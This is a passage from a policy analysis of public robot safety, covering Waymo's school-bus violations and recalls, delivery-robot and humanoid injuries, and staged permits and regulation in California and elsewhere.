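If Waymo's statement about citations is right, something it did later worked much better. Even at the lower winter rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 11 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. This estimate assumes that the district kept looking for violations as carefully as before and that Waymo's cars still met as many buses. NHTSA's statement and Waymo's can both be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter.

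Improvement was probably slow partly because the cars were passing buses for several reasons, so correcting one cause could still leave the behaviour that worried the public. Atlanta's incidents began in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault in that release, the earliest from 25 September. The agent's wrong answer in January was another kind of failure, which an update to the car's priority rules could not prevent.

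The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo also collected data on the district's buses in December, after the recall, apparently so that its cars would recognise the buses' signals better. Waymo could have collected this data before launching in Austin.

### Whether human drivers learn faster

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of Austin's school police, told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning". He compared them with human drivers, about 98% of whom did not receive a second citation in the same semester, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo had received 24 of the more than 7,000 citations the district had issued.

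Pickford is right to treat the fleet as one driver in the sense that its cars share the same software. But the fleet meets far more school buses than any one person does, so it has many more chances to repeat the violation. A fair comparison would use violations per stopped school bus encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered such a bus. It also demanded the software version, video and an explanation of the car's decision for each incident, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to respond. An outsider would need much of the same information to judge the repair.

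Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* makes the opposite argument, that a person who illegally passes a school bus may or may not learn from it, while a properly validated update can change thousands of cars at once. But human drivers can also improve as a group. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, illegal passes of Austin's buses fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after the district installed cameras and began issuing fines. That is a fall of 30% to 42%. A good software update could do much better, but Waymo's first one did not come close to ending the violations.

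### A child in Santa Monica and a petition about Tesla

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off. Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day, filed the formal report five days later, and described the injuries as minor (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo was therefore much more open than Cruise had been.

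According to Skeptic, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, which would have removed nearly 90% of its kinetic energy. Waymo says its simulation suggests that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. This is good evidence that the car reacted quickly, but a careful driver might have approached the double-parked cars more slowly. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, and news reports on Waymo in November mentioned no findings from either.

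The complaint about Tesla is at an earlier stage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA received the petition on 23 September. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the filing lists no crashes. On 9 October, NHTSA began evaluating whether to grant the petition, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA has not found a defect in the cars.

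### Repairs that reached a whole fleet

Owners of ordinary cars often ignore recall letters, so some cars never get the repair. Waymo owns its cars and updated all 3,067 of them in 12 days. A company can easily show that it installed an update, but it is harder to show that the update worked.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The truck was being towed improperly, at an angle, and both cars had the same fault in predicting how it would move. Waymo updated the whole fleet by 12 January 2024 and issued its first recall that February. But trucks are so rarely towed that way that a lack of further collisions would be weak evidence that the fix worked.

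There is better evidence that Waymo fixed the way its cars detect gates, chains and similar barriers. The cars had 16 minor collisions with such objects in roughly 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024. Waymo finished updating the fleet that December and filed a recall in May 2025, and NHTSA closed its investigation that July. At the old rate, the cars would have had about 70 more of these collisions by June 2026. That many would be hard to miss in federal crash reports, so the repair probably worked, although published counts from before and after it would be more convincing.

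A company can also act before it has a repair, by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which its vehicles are allowed to drive. Waymo's cars were at risk of driving into standing water on faster roads, so the company tightened their weather limits and updated their maps. Every affected car had the new limits by 20 April 2026, while engineers were still working on the final remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo also restricted freeway driving after some cars entered closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA recall notice. Skeptic reports that this recall involved 3,871 vehicles and 13 incidents, with no crashes or injuries.

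These restrictions are the most dependable fleet-wide fixes, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a freeway construction zone, but they protect people only while they are in force. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets in November, after two traffic incidents led California regulators to step in (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). The company refused to apply the same kind of restriction around Austin's schools, where it would have protected children while engineers looked for the remaining causes.

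### How quickly the repair is checked

The table counts days from the Cruise collision, and from the first school bus event that Waymo linked to its August release.

| Step | Cruise | Waymo and school buses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator learns of the problem | 1 day for the collision, about 11 for California to get the full video | 25 days or fewer, from the news |
| Driverless cars leave the road | 24 days | Never |
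| Update reaches every affected car | Cruise ended driverless service first | 56 days |
| Company files a recall | 36 days | 79 days |
| NHTSA opens a query into the repair | None | 410 days |

Waymo installed an update in less than two months, but NHTSA took almost another year to open a formal review of it. Although NHTSA was investigating for much of that time, children were boarding buses throughout the school year while the public had no official answer about whether the cars would stop.

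Checking could be much faster for a fault that appears often. Suppose a fleet wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000 and meets 200 stopped buses each school day. By the zero-failure rule, 15 school days, or 3,000 encounters, without a violation would give 95% confidence that an update had lowered the rate. A company could agree to such a target with the school district before installing the update, and keep its cars away from buses if the update missed it.

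Counting crashes after a software update is too slow a way to check whether it fixed a rare fault. Even at the highest rate Cruise estimated, one collision every 10 million miles, its cars would have needed to drive 30 million miles without another to show that the update had made such collisions less frequent. A failed repair could seriously injure someone in the meantime. Cruise could check the repair much sooner on a closed track by putting a dummy under a car and seeing whether the car stayed still. It could have run the same test before October 2023.

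## Delivery robots and humanoids among pedestrians

Companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to NHTSA, but no equivalent system covers pavement robots and humanoids. The evidence about them comes mostly from petitions, company statements and viral videos. It shows how these machines hurt people, but not how often. Most of the best-known accidents involved human decisions or scripted movements, so they are weak evidence about whether robots become safer by learning in public.

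### Delivery robots as obstacles

In a direct collision, a delivery robot is far less dangerous than a car. Coco Robotics says its delivery robots travel at up to about 5 mph. Avride's weigh about 150 pounds (68 kg), according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). A robot of that weight at 5 mph has roughly a thousandth of the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 30 mph.

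A low speed limit does not prevent trips, because people can fall over a robot that is barely moving. One Chicago man told reporters that he tripped over a Serve robot while hurrying for a bus in autumn 2025 and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve, quoted in Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, said he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him.

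A speed limit does not prevent obstruction either. On a pavement 1.5 metres wide, a robot 60 centimetres wide leaves 90 centimetres if it keeps to one edge, which is about what a wheelchair needs. If it stops in the middle, it leaves 45 centimetres on each side and the wheelchair user has to turn back. The University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship's robots after a student who uses a wheelchair reported that one had partly blocked a kerb ramp, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021). Crash statistics would not include such a case because there was no collision.

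### The energy of a falling humanoid

Most wheeled robots stay upright when somebody cuts their power. A humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so the emergency stop that makes other machines safe can make it collapse.

A rough estimate treats a humanoid as a uniform rod, 1.3 metres tall and weighing 35 kg, that topples about its feet. Its centre of mass drops by 0.65 metres:

energy = mass × gravity × drop = 35 × 9.81 × 0.65 ≈ 220 joules

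speed of the head at the floor = √(3 × gravity × height) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.3) ≈ 6.2 metres per second, or 14 mph

A falling robot would hit a standing child before it reached the ground. When it has tipped 45 degrees, its head is 92 centimetres from the floor, about the height of a toddler, and it has gained only 65 joules of kinetic energy. It would fall further before hitting a child sitting on the floor, and would hit with nearly twice that energy.

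The Unitree G1, a popular Chinese humanoid, weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kg) and can produce over 100 newton-metres of torque at its joints, according to figures from Futurism reported in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). The energy one joint supplies to a kick is at most its torque multiplied by the angle it turns through, so a joint turning 57 degrees (one radian) at 100 newton-metres supplies up to 100 joules.

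| Event | Energy in joules |
| --- | --- |
| Two-tonne car at 30 mph | 180,000 |
| 68 kg delivery robot at 5 mph | 170 |
| 35 kg humanoid falling flat | 220 |
| The same humanoid, 45 degrees into its fall | 65 |
| One joint in a kick | Up to 100 |

A falling humanoid can therefore carry more energy than a moving delivery robot twice its weight. Energy is only a rough guide to injury, because a hard foot hitting a face does more damage than a padded body hitting a leg. But the estimate is useful for placing a barrier, which should be further from the robot than the robot's height plus the distance it might stumble. From a lean of 5 degrees, the rod takes about a second to reach the floor, so an adult would have little time to pull a child away.

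### Chicago's pilot

Chicago's council approved a trial of delivery robots in September 2022, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022). Coco started in a small area in late 2024, and Serve followed in September 2025 with 50 robots across 14 neighbourhoods. WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026) explains that a person remotely monitors Coco's robots at all times, while Serve's mostly drive themselves.

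Josh Robertson, a resident of the Lincoln Park neighbourhood, started a petition in summer 2025 asking the city to pause the trial until officials publish findings on safety and disabled access, hold a public hearing and set clear rules. By mid-April 2026 it had more than 4,300 signatures and over 1,000 entries in its optional "incident" field. The entries included reports of collisions, injuries, and blocked wheelchairs and pushchairs.

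Both companies wanted to expand across the 1st Ward, one of the city's council districts. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, surveyed residents and refused in February 2026, though he let Coco stay in the small part of the ward where it already operated. In the 1st Ward Newsletter's *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026), he reported that 83.7% of respondents from the ward strongly disagreed with expansion. People who dislike robots were probably more likely to answer the survey, so actual opposition may be lower. But La Spata was deciding whether his constituents consented, so their opinions matter even if the robots are safe.

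Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the company answers every email from residents. Its Chicago fleet manager, Alex Nelson, argued that a burrito that does not come by robot will come "in a car or a truck or something else". Kashani's claim that every robot trip means one less car trip is too strong, because some of Chicago's couriers ride bicycles. One of them told WBEZ Chicago that robots could eventually threaten firms like his (*What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them*, 2026).

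Then, on 22 and 24 March, robots from both companies smashed into glass bus shelters, though nobody was hurt. The companies' explanations appear in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article republished by a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Kashani said that three of the Serve robot's sensors had failed at the same time, although normally one catches what another misses. Clean glass in dull light can defeat several sensors for the same reason, which can make a joint failure far more likely than if their misses were unrelated. If each sensor missed one object in 100 and the misses were unrelated, all three would miss the same object only one time in a million. Serve responded by making its robots slow down near bus shelters.

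Coco's crash had a different cause. The glass was hard to see, and a remote operator decided to steer the robot through the shelter to get around a post. Coco told its operators never to do this again and gave them more training.

Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, compared delivery robots with self-driving cars that meet "edge cases", situations developers have not yet modelled. But bus shelters are among the most ordinary objects on a city pavement, and a company could have put a clean one on a test site and driven robots at it in different light. The same test would check Serve's repair much sooner than street use could, because these crashes are rare. Coco said its crash was the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries.

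On 31 August, several Coco robots blocked a pavement when what the company called a deployment error made them change route at once as they left their station (ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026)). The trial continued to grow in early December, when Serve expanded to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. The trial will end in May 2027 unless the council acts.

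### Why petition reports cannot give a rate

People who sign a petition to pause the robots are more likely than others to have had trouble with them and to take the time to describe it. Publicity also affects the count. The petition had about 350 incident reports from 2,350 signatures on 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), and about 850 from 3,400 two months later. Reports rose from 15% to 25% of signatures, but nobody can tell whether the robots got worse, more people met them, or news stories prompted more people to write in. The campaign's own page, No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), notes that some people used the field to express worries about surveillance instead of reporting incidents.

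Other biases make the count too low. In April 2026, an Avride robot in Philadelphia bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind and, she said, kept coming at her once or twice more. She had only a scratch. Reporting it took about ten phone calls and half a day, and most people with such a minor injury would give up long before that.

Coco and Serve reported far fewer problems to the city, with just a handful of safety incidents in 2025 over nearly 30,000 miles. Both sides may be reporting honestly, since a company might record a collision but not a pedestrian stepping into the road to get past. If the robots passed 20 people per mile, they had about 600,000 encounters that year, and the 350 reports would amount to one per 1,700 encounters. If only a tenth of people with a complaint reported it, there would be one complaint per 170 encounters. The petition is still useful as a list of problems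 to test for, such as interference with emergency vehicles, which several entries mention.

### Whether anyone can calculate an injury rate

No operator in the table publishes both a complete count of injuries and the distance or time over which they happened.

| Source | Exposure | Injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starship, worldwide | 22 million km, over 10 million deliveries | No public total |
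| Coco, all cities | Over 1 million miles | No public total |
| Serve, all cities | 792 robots active on an average day in spring 2026, some of them indoors | No public total |
| Avride | No public total | No public total |
| Coco and Serve, Chicago, 2025 | Nearly 30,000 miles | At least 1 |

The Chicago figures of one injury in 30,000 miles give a very rough rate of 33 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 186. Human drivers on the streets Waymo uses have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. The robots' injury rate per mile could be anywhere from about a fifth of the drivers' rate to nearly 50 times as high, or higher if other injuries went unreported. A trip over a robot is also usually less serious than a car crash, so even a precise comparison would need to consider severity.

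The larger companies could answer the question easily. Human drivers would have about 52 injury crashes over Starship's 22 million kilometres, so a complete count of the people its robots had injured would give a fairly precise rate. Even Coco's million miles would be informative, because a fleet that injured people as often as those drivers would have only about a 2% chance of covering that distance without an injury.

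Probably no large fleet has such a clean record. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone in a city where both Serve and Coco operate. The entry is machine-written and partly contradicts itself, so it is weak evidence. Chicago's transport department already reviews monthly reports from both companies and could publish their mileage and injury counts before the council votes on the trial's future.

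### Children struck at humanoid performances

In China, companies rent out humanoids to dance and do martial arts in shopping centres, museums and tourist sites. 胡 (2026) described two accidents at such shows in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

In November 2025, a kindergarten group visited the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. An employee demonstrating a robot misjudged the safe distance, and the robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the upper lip. Her parents reached a settlement with the museum more than nine months later.

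In March 2026, four humanoids were performing on a stage in a shopping centre in Linyi, Shandong province. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots. During a martial arts routine, one robot's leg hit a boy and injured him. The rental company said that a robot could not stop a movement in time once it had received the command.

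A video of a third case, in Xinjiang, spread worldwide in June 2026. A G1 in a clown wig spun round and kicked a child in the stomach. The child fell but was not seriously injured, according to Prada.

Operators need no licence, and one former rental worker told Hu that a quick learner could master a common model in an hour or two. Zhou Di, an engineer on a national panel of technology experts, said many shows leave the robots' joints at full strength because weaker movements look less impressive. Zhou also warned that a crowd can block a robot's sensors, so organisers should not rely on it to detect a child. He recommended limits on torque, a stop button within easy reach, and solid barriers when robots kick or swing their arms. Beijing has begun testing an approval scheme for commercial robot shows.

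The injury rate is unknown because nobody publishes a count of performances, and shows without an accident rarely make the news. But the cases show that a tape cordon and verbal warnings are a poor way to keep curious children away from the robots.

### How many of these accidents involved learning

To count against learning in public, an accident has to come from something the robot learned or failed to learn.

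| Accident | Reported cause | Did learned behaviour fail? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xiangyang kick | Operator misjudged the distance | Probably not |
| Linyi kick | Routine could not be interrupted, child crossed the cordon | Probably not |
| Xinjiang kick | Not established | Unclear |
| Coco robot in bus shelter | Remote operator's decision, with glass hard to see | Mostly not |
| Serve robot in bus shelter | Three sensors missed the glass | Possibly |
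| Coco robots blocking a pavement | Deployment error | Unclear |
| Avride robot in Philadelphia | Robot continued a turn it had already begun | Possibly |

It is more likely that the robot in the Xinjiang video was performing a kick from its routine, and that nobody had kept the child out of range, than that it had gone rogue, as the Reddit post that spread the video said. Humanoids often use a learned model to stay balanced while they follow a scripted movement, so learning may have shaped how the leg moved. But more practice at kicking would not have taught the robot to check for children unless its developers had given it a way to detect them and a reason to stop.

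Supporters of early deployment can therefore fairly say that these videos are not evidence against learning robots, but the fixes that followed don't support early deployment either. As far as the companies have described them, the responses in Chicago were a rule about driving slowly near bus shelters and an instruction to staff, and neither required a robot to learn anything. The performances had no obvious safety benefit to weigh against the injuries, and the missing precautions were ones that engineers already knew about.

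### What the standards would test

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has one published standard that partly fits these machines and is drafting others.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, which it divides into mobile servants, devices that assist movement, and machines that carry people. It requires the maker to assess hazards such as instability, contact with moving parts and wrong decisions by the robot, and to verify the protections against them. A humanoid that helps at home could count as a mobile servant, but a stage performer or a pavement delivery robot doesn't fit the categories well. ISO later circulated a draft revision that would cover service robots more generally.

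ISO 25785-1 covers robots that must actively balance, including humanoids. The main problem is how to stop such a robot without it falling on someone. The standard was still a working draft in 2025, and ISO usually takes about three years to complete one. Its scope is industrial robots, so even the finished version would be written for workplaces, where employers can train people and keep visitors out. Robots in a shopping centre would need a stricter test. An examiner could, for example, press the stop button mid-kick and measure how far the leg travels and where the robot lands.

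The ISO 4448 series is the closest match for pavement robots. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Moe and Andrews describe it as a set of draft standards for how robots behave on pavements and communicate with pedestrians, and how operators report incidents. The drafts include rules for standing aside and for keeping a "shy distance" from people. A tester could check these by sending a robot towards a wheelchair user on a narrow mock pavement and recording which gives way. The series has no legal force in the United States, but a city could write parts of it into its permits. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, a review of 121 studies, Sárosi (2025) reports that researchers have also been slow to adopt safety standards.

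The September 2025 workshop at MassRobotics led to a joint report with the standards body ASTM International, the American measurement agency NIST and the Urban Robotics Foundation. The partners found that most regulations treat robots as products, vehicles or pilot projects, and that none of these categories suits a robot working among bystanders. They want untrained people to be able to tell what a robot is for and what it will do next, and emergency crews to be able to identify it quickly and intervene. They also say the robot must adapt to bystanders, but the opposite can happen. A pedestrian who met a robot in Chicago told Moe and Andrews that "we instinctively got out of its way".

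The Philadelphia collision made the problem with the categories obvious. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the federal consumer product regulator suggested trying NHTSA, which said that a slow robot on a pavement is not a motor vehicle and referred complaints to state or local authorities. Pennsylvania does require companies to report incidents within 24 hours and can suspend those that do not. Avride reported the collision, the first that the state had officially recorded.

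## Permits that widen as evidence accumulates

A city can admit a few learning robots to a small area, measure what happens, and then decide whether to admit more. California regulates driverless cars roughly this way, and several proposals would go further. The reasoning behind these schemes is good, but there seems to be very little data on how much harm they prevent or how much useful service they delay.

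### Setting a fleet cap

A staged permit usually works in four steps.

1. The robot passes a first test, often a set of scenarios on a track or in a simulator.
2. The regulator allows limited exposure, for example 50 robots in one district, or cars with safety drivers.
3. The company and the regulator measure an outcome they agreed on beforehand, such as injury crashes per million miles.
4. The regulator widens the permit, leaves it unchanged or withdraws it.

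The limit on exposure reduces the harm a hidden fault can do before anybody stops it. Suppose a city will accept five injury crashes, on average, from a serious fault that the first test missed. The fault causes 20 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the human rate on the streets Waymo uses, and each car drives 150 miles a day. The regulator acts after a third injury crash within 30 days, and then needs ten days to investigate and get the cars off the road. That leaves two crashes for those ten days:

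crashes during the response = cars × 150 miles × 10 days × 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.03 × cars

Dividing 2 by 0.03 gives a cap of about 66 cars. The table shows how much the cap depends on response speed.

| Time from third crash to cars leaving the road | Largest fleet that keeps the average at five crashes | Average crashes with 4,000 cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days | 333 | 27 |
| 10 days | 66 | 123 |
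| 30 days | 22 | 363 |

A cap on fleet size delays the first three crashes but doesn't prevent them. It limits how many more happen before the regulator learns of the first three, so a regulator that reads crash reports every day can allow far more cars than one that waits for a monthly summary.

The fault can also be harder to detect in a very small fleet. With 66 cars, the faulty fleet would have at least three injury crashes in a given 30 days about 94% of the time, but with 22 cars only about a third of the time. False alarms are a smaller problem, since 66 cars with Waymo's overall injury crash rate would trigger the rule in about one month in 900.

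The regulator also needs a rule for expansion. The 66 cars would take about 80 days to drive 0.8 million miles. If they had no injury crash in that distance, they would pass the zero-failure test for beating the human injury rate. Cars as good as Waymo's would fail that test about 40% of the time, so a sensible rule would allow a crash or two over a longer distance. If the fleet could double every three months, it would pass 4,000 cars in a year and a half. Waymo took about six years to reach that size after opening its driverless service to the general public in October 2020, so a cap like this would hardly have slowed it. But the cap would not protect against a fault introduced by an update after the fleet had grown.

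### Trials modelled on drug approval

The philosophers London and Danks (2018) proposed a more elaborate version in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that ordinary vehicle standards work because people can specify the test conditions in advance, such as the speed and surface for a brake test. But a driverless car has to recognise what kind of situation it is in, and nobody can list all the situations beforehand.

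They would therefore have a regulator approve what they call an ensemble, meaning the hardware, the software and the conditions in which the developer expects them to work. A lorry that carries parcels between a few depots and an identical lorry that delivers to any address in a city are different ensembles, so each needs its own evidence. Approval would come in three phases:

- Early testing uses simulation and closed sites to find the conditions in which the vehicle starts to fail.
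- Transitional testing moves to public roads under close monitoring. It starts in easy conditions and deliberately exposes the vehicle to harder ones.
- Confirmatory testing measures reliability in ordinary use, at first with trained engineers supervising. If a problem leads to a change, the vehicle may have to repeat earlier tests.

London and Danks think a claim such as two million miles without an accident is not very informative unless the company also reports the conditions. The regulator they propose, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), could block sales, demand data from every phase and order changes after approval.

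Only the first phase keeps the vehicle away from strangers, so the plan is as much for live deployment as for testing beforehand. London and Danks admit that the public would be part of an experiment without agreeing to it. They answer that real roads will always produce surprises, and that a regulator with the power to stop the experiment is better than the current system. But pedestrians, unlike patients in a drug trial, would still be unable to refuse.

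Reason's *Self-driving vehicles* attacks a similar proposal by the British academic Jack Stilgoe, arguing that FDA-style approval would probably kill more people by delaying safer technology. London and Danks accept that their scheme would slow some development but think the benefits outweigh the delay. Neither side estimates how many lives are at stake. The objection about delay is strongest in the confirmatory phase, when the evidence may already show that the car is safer than human drivers but the regulator still wants more.

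### Conditions for experimenting on the public

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, treats the introduction of any unfamiliar technology as an experiment on society. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) adapts the ethics of medical research into 16 conditions for conducting such experiments responsibly. He asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body and protections for the people exposed. He does not require individual consent, because that would let one person veto something that benefits everybody else.

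Chicago's trial of delivery robots is a useful case to compare with some of his conditions.

| Condition | Chicago's trial |
| --- | --- |
| Companies first use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks | Doubtful, since they could have tested the robots against glass bus shelters on a private site |
| A democratic body approves the experiment | Met, because the city council voted for it |
| The people exposed receive information | Partly met, because the city gets monthly reports but residents have no full count of injuries |
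| They can influence the experiment | Partly met, because one alderman refused expansion after surveying residents |
| They can withdraw | Not met, unless they avoid the pavement |

If applied as strict requirements, the conditions would rule out nearly every robot on a public pavement, because people cannot withdraw from a street they need to use. Van de Poel calls his list a first attempt, and it probably works better as a set of questions for a council to ask. The first condition is the most demanding for companies, because it would forbid them to use the public to learn anything they could reasonably have learned on a test site.

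A city can also start with places where staff can supervise robots closely, such as airports and hospitals. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* suggests trying out public robots there before moving to broader public spaces, with disability advocates helping to design and evaluate the trials. But many hospital patients are frail, so a hospital trial would need a stronger first test than the ease of supervision suggests.

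### More permits for bigger fleets

Koopman and Missy Cummings want robotaxi companies to have to get additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Issues in Science and Technology. A large fleet can fail in ways that a small one cannot. Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut, whereas fifty cars with the same software would have disrupted only a few junctions.

A regulator could not have predicted this from crash rates, because the cars' driving was not the main problem. A permit for a larger fleet should therefore require a different test, such as a simulated power cut. The company would have to show that its remote staff could keep up and that emergency services could still reach somebody by phone.

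### The safety case and who checks it

Many staged schemes use a safety case to justify each expansion. The safety case begins with a claim, for example that a delivery robot is acceptably safe on dry pavements in four districts at up to 4 mph. The company divides this into smaller claims and provides evidence for each one. To show that the robot will stop before touching a child, it might present 300 track runs with a child-sized dummy. It must also argue that those runs represent the conditions the robot will meet in use. A reviewer might notice that all 300 took place in daylight, while the permit would also cover evenings.

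California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews the safety cases of driverless car companies and may consult outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies have to submit only a comprehensive description of the safety case. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the description must show how the evidence supports the case, but companies don't have to submit all the evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". The department also lets companies choose which engineering standards to follow, because no single standard covers the safety of automated driving.

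This makes the review manageable, but it limits what the department can find. A reviewer who reads only the description can spot a gap in the argument, such as the missing evening tests, but cannot easily tell whether the company miscounted its failures or left out inconvenient results. Requiring outside experts to inspect a random sample of the underlying evidence would help, at a moderate cost.

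A safety case can also fail because its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft type had a recent safety case. The official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service must be safe. A robot company with a good crash record could easily make the same mistake when it moves to a new city or a faster road.

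### Waymo's own release process

Waymo has set its own stages, which no federal law requires. It usually enters a city with trained specialists in the driver's seat, then runs empty cars or carries only employees, and later accepts public riders. According to papers by its staff, the company judges whether a software release is ready by criteria that include predicted crash risk and performance in simulated near-collisions, and senior managers make the final decision.

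This is probably one reason for Waymo's good crash record, but Waymo both sets the criteria and decides whether it has met them. The August 2025 release that made some cars drive past stopped school buses had gone through the company's own process.

Waymo's decisions about freeways in 2026 also went wrong. In May, it stopped freeway rides because its cars had been entering construction zones. It resumed them in late July after updating the software, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

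The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident. It called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier restrictions and corrective actions had not prevented the new incidents. The department will not lift the ban until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

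The DMV's order did not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets. The company is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so in effect it has gone back a stage on that type of road. A year earlier, the DMV had expanded Waymo's permitted area, which until then had covered mainly the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles (CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). A regulator that can widen or narrow a permit has less reason to tolerate a fault than one that can only impose a total ban.

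### California's revised rules

California's current rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to deploy its vehicles commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for cars, 500,000 for heavy lorries and 10,000 for low-speed vehicles. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

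The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. An average human driver would cover 50,000 miles without an injury crash about 83% of the time, and a car five times as dangerous would do so 39% of the time. The distance is enough to identify a car that constantly gets stuck or brakes for no reason, but the decision to remove the driver has to rest mainly on the safety case.

The rules help more after a company has its permit. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions when safety requires it. The department has to notice a problem and act, whereas Koopman and Cummings propose that a company apply again when its fleet reaches a set size. Companies must also report the miles they drive, which NHTSA has declined to require in its national crash reporting order. Emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct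 its fleet to leave within two minutes.

The DMV has stopped collecting reports of every disengagement because it found that they gave little insight into safety. Companies now report a test driver's takeover only if it followed a malfunction or a loss of performance that kept the system from driving reliably. This excludes many harmless cases, but it could also hide useful evidence. If a car steers towards another vehicle, as Avride's did, and the safety driver prevents the crash, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV should make clear that companies must report such cases.

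California has also added penalties. Police have been able to send companies formal notices of traffic violations since July 2026. From 2028, a company could face a fine of up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

### How other legal systems limit exposure

| System | Permission before driverless use | Main limit on exposure |
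| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Two testing stages, then a deployment permit | Permitted area, with further restrictions if needed |
| US federal law | None if the maker certifies that the vehicle complies | 2,500 vehicles a year for a maker with an exemption |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorisation of the vehicle, and a licence or permit for the operator | Conditions attached to each |
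| EU rules of 2022 | Type approval of the driving system | 1,500 cars of one type a year |
| UN Regulation 157 | Type approval of a Level 3 motorway system | Originally 60 km/h, later 130 km/h |
| Beijing | City permits for each stage | Where the human supervisor sits |

Britain sets a more demanding target than a positive risk balance. The Act requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, so the comparison leaves out drunk and distracted drivers. Withholding safety information from the authorities can be a crime. The government planned to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. A taxi-like service also needs the local licensing authority's consent, so a city can refuse one.

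The EU's limit of 1,500 cars is a fleet cap, but it comes from general rules for small production runs, not from a calculation of tolerable harm. It applies to each vehicle type per year, so several companies could together put many more on the same streets.

Countries that apply UN Regulation 157 first accepted systems that drove themselves in slow motorway traffic, then raised the maximum speed after a 2022 amendment. Negotiators set June 2026 as the target for a much broader regulation on automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of the company and monitoring of systems in use.

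Beijing's testing permits moved the human supervisor away from the controls in stages, from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then the back seat and finally a remote centre. These stages are easy to understand and enforce. But the Tesla crashes in Austin suggest that a person in the passenger seat may prevent few collisions, so the intermediate stages could provide less protection than they appear to.

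### The Cybercab and self-certification

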